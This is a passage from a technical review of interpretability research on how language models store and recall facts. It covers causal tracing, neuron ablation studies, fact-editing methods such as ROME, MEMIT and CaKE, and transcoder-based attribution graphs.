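- "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" traced to layer 16.
- "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" traced to layer 12.
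- "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" traced to layer 20.

Causal tracing pointed to layer 18 for one wording of a fact about the Space Needle and to layer 14 for another. Benz and colleagues conclude that the method may not be able to assign a fact to a single layer. They add that the results tended to fall in a similar region of the model, and that the variation needs a proper study.

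The first and third prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower". Later words cannot affect the states at "Tower", so GPT-2 XL must process the name identically in both. If both traces peaked at that token, the shift from layer 16 to layer 20 must come from the method's random noise or from how the model used the restored state when processing the rest of the prompt, not from looking up the tower in a different layer. A causal trace therefore partly measures how later components use a state, as well as what the state contains.

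Layers 12 to 20 are nine of the model's 48 layers, about the width of the band that Meng and colleagues had to restore to get a large effect. The example is consistent with their view that recall builds up over a range of layers, and it undermines any attempt to treat the peak of a trace as a fact's location.

### Athletes and their sports

*Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, is the most thorough attempt to find out how particular MLPs retrieve facts. The team studied how Pythia-2.8b recalls whether each of about 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football.

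A reduced version of the model keeps only the parts needed to identify an athlete's sport from their name. For two-token names, attention heads in the first two layers bring the first name to the surname's position. Five MLP layers, numbered 2 to 6, then turn the combined name into a state from which a simple linear readout can identify the sport. This reduced model was right 86% of the time on a filtered set of names. The result supports the localized-memory view at the level of layers, since the lookup works without attention in those five layers.

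The team then tried to explain the lookup neuron by neuron and, by their own account, mostly failed. Their simplest hypothesis was that single neurons detect whole names. A neuron could do this by computing

ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1)

which is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. If neurons worked like this, each could add the athlete's properties in one step. Three tests went against the idea:

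1. The five layers should work independently, but cutting the connections between them impaired recall, especially the connections from layer 2.
2. The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, a neuron's effect on one fact said almost nothing about its effect on another, except for two facts that were both years.
3. The neurons that affect the answer directly should combine the two names themselves. In the median case, only about 23% of a neuron's extra response to the full name arose in that neuron, so earlier layers had already done much of the combining.

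For the third test, the team measured a neuron's extra response as

E(A, B) − E(not A, B) − E(A, not B) + E(not A, not B)

where A means that the first name is Michael, B means that the surname is Jordan, and E is the average activation. The result is zero if the neuron merely adds up evidence from the two names, and positive if it responds specially to the combination.

A second hypothesis was that early layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code, which later layers look up. Some scrambling is useful because a neuron that only adds up evidence cannot respond to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also responding to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. The team found that the layers did break up this additive structure. But the accuracy of a linear readout of the sport rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. If early layers only scrambled names, it should have stayed at chance until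 the lookup began. Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones, so the early layers already depended on what the model had learned. The team rejected the strict version of the hypothesis and found a looser one very hard to test.

One neuron in layer 5 did have an obvious role. It was more active for baseball players than for other athletes, and removing it made "baseball" less likely. The usual causal test would count it as part of the store for each player's sport. But it responds to baseball players in general, and it works partly by strengthening a signal that earlier layers have already produced. It also responded to unrelated text, including "External" in the heading "External Links". Its apparent importance depended on how it was removed. Replacing its activation with an average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, while zeroing it raised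 the loss to 0.559, an increase more than three times as large.

The team thinks the lookup may have no simpler structure. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball does not help anyone work out what George Brett plays, so nothing in training favors tidy intermediate steps. They suggest treating these layers as a large table and studying how later components use its output. If they are right, failing to find a fact in individual neurons is poor evidence that the layers do not contain it.

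### The Lion King neurons

Interest in small groups of neurons revived in 2026, when the interpretability company Goodfire published an essay that showed the effect of removing one such group from Qwen3-32B. The model had answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain, but it answered "Simba", the hero, after the researchers removed 18 "Lion King" neurons. The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 without these neurons, compared with 0.91 when the researchers instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

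In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is necessary and whether its effect depends on the content of the question. He could not run a model that large, so he chose his own groups of 12 neurons in smaller models. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. He intervened only at the last token of the prompt.

#### Study 1: capitals

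The first study used Qwen3-0.6B and ten questions about capitals, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the margin, the logit of the right letter minus that of the wrong one. He selected neurons in two layers by how much the margin fell when he zeroed them.

The resulting groups passed all the usual checks. Zeroing all 12 neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons hardly changed it. The neurons' effects added up almost perfectly, and their pattern barely changed when the questions were rephrased. Zeroing a group chosen on these questions also cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

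Then Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with those from other capital questions. The margin changed by 1% or less. If the margin changes by g for each unit of a neuron's activation, the two interventions have these effects:

Zeroing: g · a

Swapping: g · (a − a′)

Here a is the activation on the question and a′ the activation on another question. The typical activation was 2.53, and the typical difference from the neuron's average on other questions was only 0.12. Zeroing the activation therefore removed about 20 times as much signal as swapping in that average would, and nearly all of that signal was the same for every capital. The same neuron was the most important for all ten questions, so it is unlikely to hold anything about Paris.

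Yavuz's study shows that a search by zeroing neurons can return ones with no detectable connection to the fact, and that a comparison with random neurons will not reveal the mistake. Qwen3-0.6B may still have neurons specific to Paris. Yavuz looked only at the last token and at two layers, and the answers were letters, so the model may have recalled the capital earlier.

#### Study 2: two-step questions

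In the second study, the alternative answer was itself informative. Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba, the "bridge", and then Scar, who killed Simba's father. Yavuz kept the questions that each model answered correctly by a clear enough margin.

For each question, 12 neurons were selected and their activations were replaced with those from a prompt containing only the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" An answer counts as flipped when the bridge entity (the answer to that first step) gets a higher logit than the correct answer.

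| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answers flipped by the 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Generated answers starting with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Answers flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median size of the smallest subset that flips the answer | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Flipped questions where separate subsets each work | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

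Flipping the answer rarely required the full group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that worked had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. For many questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer.

Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. Among the answers that the full group flipped, separate subsets also worked for 13 of the 15 with a margin below 4, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data and treats the pattern as exploratory, but it would follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose each of the 12 neurons shifts the margin by one unit. With a margin of 3, any four neurons flip the answer, so there are many separate sets of four. With a margin of 7, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap. Separate subsets therefore need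 not mean separate copies of the fact, as with Hochman and colleagues' alternative paths.

These groups were more specific than those in the first study. On its own question, a group typically shifted the margin by 1.5 to 1.9 times the margin's original size. The same neurons shifted the margin of other questions by only 0.09 to 0.18 times, even with activations from the matching first step. However, replacing a group's activations with those from an unrelated two-step question still removed 85% to 92% of the margin in the median case. Much of the effect therefore comes from removing support for the right answer, and only part of it from adding information about Simba.

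Even that part may not be a stored fact. The new activations come from a run in which the model was about to output "Simba". Neurons near the end of the computation could promote that name after earlier components have recalled it, and copying their activations would have the same effect. Yavuz does not claim that the groups encode the bridge exclusively, or that his results apply to Goodfire's 18 neurons. The study is small, with at most 11 questions per model and one random group for each.

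### How the ablation decides what counts

The problem in Yavuz's first study could also affect both knowledge circuits and knowledge neurons. Yao and colleagues selected the edges of their knowledge circuits by zeroing them, so an edge could be selected for carrying a signal that is the same for France, Spain and every other country. Their comparison with random circuits would not reveal such edges, just as comparison with random neurons did not reveal the problem in Yavuz's groups. The score that Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons has the same weakness because it also measures the effect of zeroing.

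Dai and colleagues' neurons were most active on sentences that stated the fact, which is some evidence that they are specific to it. Causal tracing is less likely to pick out signals that are not specific to the fact, because restoring a signal that is identical in the clean and corrupted runs has no effect. But noise can also destroy general information about the subject, such as that it is a place, and restoring a state would bring that back too.

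*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* shows why no ablation is correct for every purpose. Its clearest example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so researchers know what each part does. At each position, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only information about position. Zeroing that edge breaks the program, so by that test it belongs to the circuit. Replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so by this second test it does not belong. Conmy and colleagues had searched for circuits with methods based on replacement but judged the results against the circuit defined by zeroing, and the methods appeared to make mistakes. When the search and the reference circuit used the same kind of ablation, all three methods they had tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

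Zeroing activations finds whatever the model needs to produce "French", including the parts that make it name a language, while swapping in activations from a prompt about Spain isolates what it knows about France. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) found that the difference between zero and mean ablation varies by task. In models trained to edit strings of symbols, the two methods gave similar results for operations on two strings but not for operations on one.

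Other details of the test can matter as much as the replacement value. In the original evaluation, the John-and-Mary circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. In the re-examination, removing edges instead of whole nodes gave substantially higher scores, and one reasonable combination of choices put the median well above 100%. The order of averaging also changed the score. For example, if the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2, dividing the averages gives 80%, but averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

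### Replies from defenders of MLP storage

Most of this evidence is compatible with the view that MLPs store facts. Even if facts have no dedicated neurons or exact layers, a band of MLP layers could still contain the associations, as the athlete study suggests. A flawed search for a stored fact also does not show that the fact is absent.

Another reply draws on MLPs built to store facts. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) contrast their approach with the "forensic" one of taking a trained model apart to find its facts. Because they choose which facts their MLPs store, these MLPs could help test the disputed methods. If a search for knowledge neurons gave inconsistent results on an MLP built to hold the facts, inconsistent results on a pre-trained model would be weak evidence that its MLPs don't store facts.

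Defenders can also argue that these neurons are useful for studying and improving recall. In *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, Wang, Chen and colleagues used them to follow recall at each step of a reasoning problem. They found that models sometimes took shortcuts instead of recalling the facts they needed, and that strengthening recall improved reasoning. This is good evidence that the neurons take part in recall, but it doesn't show whether they contain the facts, because amplifying a component that only passes facts on could help just as much.

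## What editing a fact reveals about where it is

Editing looks like a stricter test of a fact's location than ablation. Many kinds of damage can stop a model from answering "French" when asked for the language of France, but making it answer "Spanish" for France alone seems to require changing the weights that hold the fact. Meng and colleagues reasoned this way after causal tracing led them to the middle MLP layers. They argued that if they could insert a new fact there that held across different wordings and didn't affect other subjects, they would have shown how the model stores facts.

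Successfully editing a fact in the middle layers is poor evidence that it is stored there if similar edits work equally well in layers that do not hold the fact.

### Writing a fact into one layer

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer as a memory W that turns a key k, the activations of the layer's neurons, into a value Wk. To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, ROME works as follows:

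1. **Choose a key for the subject.** Run the model on "Space Needle" after each of 50 short random texts, and average the neuron activations at the last token of the name. This gives k*.
2. **Optimize a value for the new object.** Keep the weights fixed and search for a vector v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were.
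3. **Solve for the weight change.** Find the matrix that outputs exactly v* for k* and otherwise disturbs the layer's stored values as little as possible.

The solution to the last step is

W_new = W + (v* − W k*) (C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ k*)

The matrix C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys that the layer normally receives. Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one.

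For any other key k, the output changes by (v* − W k*) multiplied by

share(k) = (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*)

The share is 1 for the edited subject and should ideally be 0 for every other subject, which is impossible when keys overlap. In the earlier toy example, the keys are (1, 0) for France, (0, 1) for Spain and (0.6, 0.8) for Japan. If we edit France without using C, Spain gets none of the change and Japan gets 0.60 of it. With C computed from these three keys, Spain's share is −0.29 and Japan's is 0.37. The sum of the squared shares for Spain and Japan falls from 0.36 to 0.22, but the edit now affects Spain as well as Japan.

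The key identifies only the subject. The relation enters through v*, which ROME optimizes on prompts about a single relation. The penalty protects only one other kind of prompt, so v* can also promote "Paris" in answers to other questions about the Space Needle. *ALOE* (2026), which proposes a different editor, separates the "write" problem of what to add from the "address" problem of which internal states should receive it.

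Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts that they wrote for this purpose. An edit counts as successful if the new object becomes more probable than the old one. For similar subjects, whose answers should stay the same, the old object should remain more probable. These are the percentages for GPT-2 XL:

| Method | Edited statement | Other wordings | Similar subjects |
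|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Editing Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |

Meng and colleagues also applied ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and generalized best around layer 18, close to where causal tracing had found the largest average effects. They took this match as confirmation that the middle MLPs store the facts. But the fine-tuning in the table also changed a single layer and did much more damage to facts about similar subjects, so the quality of an edit depends on the method as well as the location.

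### Spreading the change over several layers

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts. Their editor, MEMIT, changes a range of MLP layers, which in GPT-J is layers 3 to 8. It first finds a target state z for the subject's last token after layer 8, chosen so that the model gives the new answer. If h is the current state there, layer l has to add

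r_l = (z − h) / (8 − l + 1)

MEMIT assigns layer 3 a sixth of the gap to close, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and layer 8 all that is left. If each layer closes exactly its assigned share, all six contribute equally. MEMIT recomputes the gap after each layer because changing one layer alters the inputs to the next.

Within a layer, it inserts all the new facts at once with the weight change

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁ K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

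The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, the columns of R are the changes in output still needed to store them, and C₀ is a scaled version of C that sets how strongly MEMIT protects old facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT optimize the same objective. ROME requires the new value to be exact, while MEMIT only minimizes its squared error along with the errors on old facts.

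After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% when the researchers applied ROME to one fact after another. This success does not show that each of the six edited layers originally held a sixth of each fact, because MEMIT's formula would divide the change evenly among them wherever the facts were stored.

### Whether tracing predicts where edits work

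Meng and colleagues found the match in averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether it also holds for individual facts. If it does, and tracing places one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, then editing should work best in layer 5 for the first fact and in layer 17 for the second.

They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and ran ROME at nine of its 28 layers. For each fact and layer, they measured two things. The tracing effect was the share of the correct answer's lost probability that came back when they restored five adjacent MLP outputs, using whichever token gave the largest effect. The rewrite score was

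(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises this probability from 0.01 to 0.90 scores about 0.90.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits in layers 4–9 changed them easily.

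Part of the result reflects how easily ROME succeeds. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. To see whether another kind of edit would depend more on location, Hase and colleagues tried several tasks. For a prompt saying that the Autonomous University of Madrid is located in Spain, these were:

- **Error injection:** make the model answer "Sweden", as in the original test.
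- **Tracing reversal:** make it give the answer it produces when noise corrupts the subject.
- **Fact erasure:** make "Spain" less probable.
- **Fact amplification:** make "Spain" more probable.
- **Fact forcing:** make it answer "Spain" even though noise corrupts the subject, as in causal tracing.

They combined these tasks with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one or five layers. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The relation was clearest for fact forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points. Fact erasure is the most informative case because removing a fact should be easiest where the fact is stored, and tracing added little there too. The results were similar with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, other measures of edit success, and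 a localization method based on zeroing.

Hase and colleagues' main explanation is that the edit overrides the other layers. Suppose five layers each add one unit of support for "Spain". An edit to a sixth layer that adds eight units for "Sweden" changes the answer, even though the original five units are still there. They summarize this as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this puzzling because rearranging a transformer's layers usually damages it badly, which suggests that it should matter where information enters.

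If any middle MLP could store any fact, as Meng and colleagues conjectured, edits should succeed across the middle layers wherever the original fact is. The missing correlation would then be compatible with storage in MLPs, though it is still an objection to using edits as proof of that storage. The interchangeable paths that Hochman and colleagues found would also help explain the mismatch, since a trace could identify one path while an edit works through another. Traces of single facts may also be too unreliable to predict anything, given how far their peaks move when the wording changes.

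Hase and colleagues do not dismiss causal tracing. It drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average.

### What an edit does to a circuit

Yao and colleagues compared circuits before and after an edit, which shows how the rest of the model uses the new information. Their main example is the prompt "Platform Controller Hub was created by", with "Intel" as the new answer. They made the edit with ROME and with FT-M, which fine-tunes one MLP layer to produce the answer.

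Before the edit, the mover head L15H3 attended to "controller" and promoted it. After a ROME edit, the same head promoted "Intel", which was the top prediction by layer 15. When Yao and colleagues used FT-M to edit the first MLP layer, that layer alone gave "Intel" a logit above 10 and immediately made it the top token. They saw the same contrast when they edited layers 6, 12 and 18 of GPT-2 Medium, where the new answer rose to the top at the edited layer with FT-M but peaked a few layers later with ROME.

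The behaviour of head L15H3 bears on the dispute over attention. ROME changed only MLP weights, yet the head began to output "Intel". Its output therefore depended on what the MLP had placed at the subject, as with the copying head in the earlier toy example.

Both edits also affected an answer they were not meant to change. When asked who created Windows Server, the edited models tended to answer "Intel". One explanation for this in ROME's case is that the keys for the two computing terms overlap, so Windows Server receives a large share of the change. Yao and colleagues conclude that edits may add signals to a circuit without altering what the model had stored. Their example is consistent with that conclusion but cannot test it, because the unedited model gave "Intel", the correct answer for the edited fact, a probability of nearly zero. It therefore had no accessible record of that answer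 for the edit to overwrite.

### Questions that need two facts

Editing a fact should also change the answers to questions that depend on it. Yao and colleagues edited a model to change the designer Thierry Mugler's home country from France to China, then asked it for the official currency and the capital of his home country. These are two-hop questions, which link two facts through a bridge entity, here the country. The unedited model answered both correctly, but the edited model answered "China" both times. A mover head that had extracted the second-hop answer now extracted "China".

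This failure follows from how ROME computes its value. The edit strengthens "China" at Mugler's name whatever the question is, much as subject heads promote "basketball" even when the question is about Michael Jordan's country. If the signal for "China" is strong enough, it outweighs the output of the heads that promote currencies.

Yao and colleagues also measured how much of each single-hop circuit reappears in the two-hop circuit:

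| Single-hop circuit | Nodes that reappear | Edges that reappear |
|---|---|---|
| First hop | 83.33% | 63.20% |
| Second hop | 70.27% | 45.27% |
| Both hops merged into one relation | 71.42% | 49.42% |

The last row covers relations such as "mother tongue", which can stand in for "the language of someone's home town". The overlaps suggest that the model reuses much of its single-hop circuitry. However, circuits for unrelated tasks also share many nodes, and Yao and colleagues don't report that overlap here as a baseline.

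A model may reuse nodes without working through the hops in order. When Yao and colleagues deleted the first hop from the prompt and kept only the second relation and the person's name, GPT-2 and TinyLlama could still give the two-hop answer. The model might have associated Mugler directly with the euro, in which case editing his country would not necessarily change the currency.

In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility on questions a model could answer without the first hop. After they edited the first-hop fact, about 65% of the answers changed to match it. Direct associations therefore do not explain most of these cases, and the model seems to have filled in the missing hop itself.

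### Why an edit to one layer can miss the second hop

Yao, Fang and colleagues describe a circuit for two-hop questions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Early layers compute the bridge entity at the end of the first-hop phrase. Middle layers move it and the second relation to the last token, and later layers produce the answer. To test this, they replaced the bridge entity's representation at the last token, for example swapping France for China in a question about currency. The answer changed accordingly in 85% of cases for Llama and 97% for Qwen. Replacing the relation worked in only about 55% of cases, so the evidence for that part of the circuit is weaker.

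An edit in an early layer comes too soon for questions where the model must first infer the subject. Suppose someone edits the official language of Japan to Korean, then asks for the official language of the country where Sony is based. The prompt never mentions Japan, the bridge entity that the model must infer. On questions that Llama answered correctly, the bridge entity first became detectable around layer 6 at the end of the first-hop phrase, and around layer 13 at the last token. ROME had edited layer 5, so by the time the model has worked out "Japan", it has passed the layer where the edit would retrieve "Korean", and later layers still supply "Japanese".

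A late edit should have the opposite weakness. WISE, an editor that adds new weights to a later layer, should miss an edited fact when the model needs it for the first hop, because the model has already used the old bridge entity. Yao, Fang and colleagues compared the two methods on two-hop questions:

| Editor | Llama, first hop edited | Llama, second hop edited | Qwen, first hop edited | Qwen, second hop edited |
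|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (early layer) | 16.66 | 7.81 | 10.57 | 8.33 |
| WISE (later layer) | 49.85 | 67.36 | 8.33 | 33.59 |

All four comparisons go in the predicted direction. But ROME scored only 16.66 in Llama even when the edited fact came first, where its timing should have been right. Missing the second hop therefore only partly explains ROME's low scores, and the dominance of the new object, as in the Mugler example, may also contribute.

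An edit that changes the answer to a direct question can fail to reach the second hop of a multi-hop question because each layer has its own MLP weights. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) studies models in which successive processing steps can use the same memory. One memory expert carried 93–98% of the weight for a fact, and intervening on other experts left recall intact. If the second hop uses the same expert as a direct question, one edit can reach both.

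### Training a model to use the new fact

Yao, Fang and colleagues' remedy, CaKE (Circuit-aware Knowledge Editing), trains the model on questions that require the new fact at different stages. Suppose the edit makes someone a citizen of Japan. In one training question, Japan appears on page 6 of a book and China on page 72, and the model has to name the page that mentions the person's country. It has to retrieve "Japan" first and then use it to find the page. Another question identifies the person only by the color of their clothes, so the model has to work out who the person is before it can retrieve the country.

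CaKE then trains small additions to the MLP weights in every layer using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. These are the percentages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MQuAKE-CF, a set of questions with two to four hops:

| Method | What it edits | Individual hops | Whole questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | One early MLP layer | 86.8 | 17.6 |
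| MEMIT | Several early MLP layers | 76.3 | 11.5 |
| WISE | A later MLP layer | 38.2 | 24.0 |
| IFMET | Early and later MLP layers | 81.9 | 23.2 |
| LoRA | Weight additions trained on the bare fact | 66.0 | 27.6 |
| CaKE | MLP layers throughout, with the new questions | 90.6 | 57.3 |

IFMET's score suggests that editing both early and later layers is not enough alone. The special questions helped less on the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, where ordinary LoRA reached 53.2% on whole questions and CaKE reached 65.4%.

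*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* uses circuits more directly. Its method, MCircKE, chains the original facts into a multi-hop prompt, such as a question about the head of state of Fernando Santos's country of citizenship, and pairs it with the same question about Lionel Messi. It scores every edge with EAP-IG and keeps the highest-scoring ones (4,000 in GPT-2 Large). It then applies LoRA only to the attention and MLP weights that those edges connect.

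The researchers also restored single components to see which hop each one supports. In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, heads that mainly helped recover the bridge entity had a median layer of 23, compared with 31 for heads that mainly helped with the final answer. More than half of the influential heads helped with both, so the two hops overlap, but the model tends to recover the bridge entity first.

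### Circuit knowledge or extra examples

CaKE's results alone cannot show that its gains come from circuit analysis. That analysis inspired its training questions, but the method never locates a circuit for the fact it edits. The LoRA baseline was trained only on the bare fact, so CaKE's advantage could come from training on multi-hop questions of any kind. A fairer baseline would train on the same number of multi-hop questions, written without the circuit analysis.

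*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* comes closer to separating the two because it tests MCircKE with and without CaKE's examples. The table rearranges its multi-hop scores on MQuAKE-3K-v2:

| Model | Weights trained | Single-hop edit only | With CaKE's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | No circuit selection (LoRA, CaKE) | 24.1 | 35.0 |
| GPT-2 Large | Circuit only (MCircKE) | 50.4 | 47.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | No circuit selection (LoRA, CaKE) | 25.6 | 40.5 |
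| GPT-2 XL | Circuit only (MCircKE) | 49.0 | 49.4 |

Without circuit selection, adding multi-hop examples to the training text raises the score by 11 to 15 points. With circuit selection, the examples make almost no difference in GPT-2 XL and lower the score by 3 points in GPT-2 Large. Circuit selection adds 23 to 26 points without the examples and 9 to 12 with them. The extra text therefore cannot explain all the gains, and choosing which weights to train seems to matter more.

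Still, MCircKE gets some multi-hop information in another form, because it finds its circuit on a prompt that chains the edited relation to the other facts in the test question, using the old answers. Someone correcting a fact in practice would not know which later questions will depend on it. To measure how much this advance knowledge helps, one could find the circuit on a direct question about the fact, then test on the same multi-hop questions.

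An ablation on 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large gives more detail about which weights matter:

| Weights trained | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| All modules | 61.40 | 39.30 |
| All MLPs | 58.85 | 26.00 |
| Random edges, same number as the circuit | 26.35 | 15.13 |
| The circuit | 73.17 | 67.73 |

Training only the MLPs works nearly as well as training the whole model for direct questions, but much worse for multi-hop ones. The researchers infer that changing the weights that store a fact is not enough without also changing the routes that use it. This is reasonable evidence that attention weights help an edit spread, but not that they held the original fact. Hase and colleagues' results undermine the inference from where an edit works to where a fact is stored.

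Random edges are also a weak control, as in earlier circuit studies, and here training them gave poor results even on direct questions. MCircKE's circuits for different questions overlap much more than random sets do, so many of the selected weights may be useful for almost any edit. Training the circuit for an unrelated fact would show whether the gain depends on the right circuit or just on influential weights.

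The size of the advantage also varies between models and studies. On GPT-J, MCircKE scored 59.3 and CaKE 56.3. On Qwen2.5-7B, *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* reports 46.2 for MCircKE, 39.0 for ROME and 35.4 for CaKE. Yao, Fang and colleagues had reported 8.8 for ROME and 63.1 for CaKE on the instruction-tuned version, so scores from the two studies are not comparable. MCircKE's evaluation covered only one edit at a time, whereas *SCAN* (2026), which selects finer units to edit, reports near-perfect scores after 1,000 sequential edits.

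### What a successful edit can establish

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit to a model's internal representations at a given location, and then at random locations. In their example, the best edits at random locations could be as effective as aligning the whole model. They conclude that a successful local edit provides little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour. Their edits changed representations, whereas ROME changes weights, but the same logic applies.

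Researchers still infer where facts are stored from where edits work best. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) edited medical facts in four separate bands of layers in Llama and Qwen models, found that edits almost always worked best in layers 4 to 8, and concluded that the models store medical knowledge mainly in shallower layers. But early edits have an advantage regardless of where the facts are stored, because they change the subject's state before later attention heads copy from it and leave more layers to process the new information. *LSTMem* (2026) ran a similar experiment on Qwen3.5-2B and concluded only that the results of editing depend on the depth of the edited layers.

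Evidence from the internals of edited models suggests that edits often leave the old fact in place. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that ROME and MEMIT work by making attention heads attend too strongly to the edited subject, which keeps the model from giving its original answer. A sparse mask over the weights, trained on a small set of edits, removed this effect and recovered the original answers for edited facts outside that set. This fits ROME's update, which cancels the edited layer's old output for one key but leaves all other layers' contributions unchanged.

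An edited answer can also emerge at a different depth from a learned one. Benz and colleagues used ROME at layer 17 to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. In the logit lens, "Germany" was the top token by layer 24, whereas in the unedited model, tokens related to South Africa did not enter the top ten until layer 39. If the edit had simply replaced the stored birthplace, we would expect the new answer to emerge at a similar depth. This is only one example, but it is consistent with the mask experiment.

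A successful edit shows that the changed weights can control the answer and that later components use what those weights produce. Edits that work best at the last token of the subject suggest that later heads retrieve information from that position, and an edit that fails on the second hop suggests that the model needed the fact after the edited layer. To support the claim that a fact is stored in a particular place, researchers would have to show that changing that place removes the old fact, that no mask or rewording brings it back, and that equally strong changes elsewhere do not have the same effect.

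## Circuits drawn from single neurons and learned features

Yao and colleagues' circuit for the French prompt includes MLP 17 as a single node, so it doesn't show which of the layer's neurons matter or what they respond to. A single graph with smaller nodes could show both what an MLP memory contains and how the rest of the model uses it.

Neurons are the obvious smaller unit, but for several years most researchers avoided them because many respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons. A team at Anthropic therefore trained a second network to imitate the MLPs with units that are easier to interpret, and drew circuits from those units. In 2026, several groups argued that the second network was often unnecessary.

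### Replacing the MLPs

A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the same input. It has many more units than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active on any token. These units, called features, often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

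a_l = JumpReLU(W_enc,l · x_l)

ŷ_l = Σ_(k≤l) W_dec,k→l · a_k

Here x_l is the residual stream at layer l, a_l contains the feature activations, and ŷ_l approximates the real MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimizes the squared error in ŷ_l plus a penalty on active features.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. The largest for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features.

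Ameisen and colleagues build a replacement model by substituting the features for all the MLPs. For the 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because they had left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. They cannot use a replacement that disagrees with the original this often to explain a particular answer, so they correct it separately for each prompt.

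### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output on one prompt. The procedure is:

1. **Replace the MLPs.** Run the original model on the prompt, then substitute the transcoder's features. Wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output, add an error node that supplies the difference. The corrected model now gives exactly the original output.
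2. **Freeze the attention patterns and normalization.** Fix the attention weights, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, at their values from the original run. The input to each feature is then a linear function of the earlier features' activations.
3. **Compute the contributions.** For each pair of features s and t, multiply the activation of s by the total strength of the linear paths from s to t. These paths run through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.
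4. **Prune.** Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

The contribution in step 3 is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

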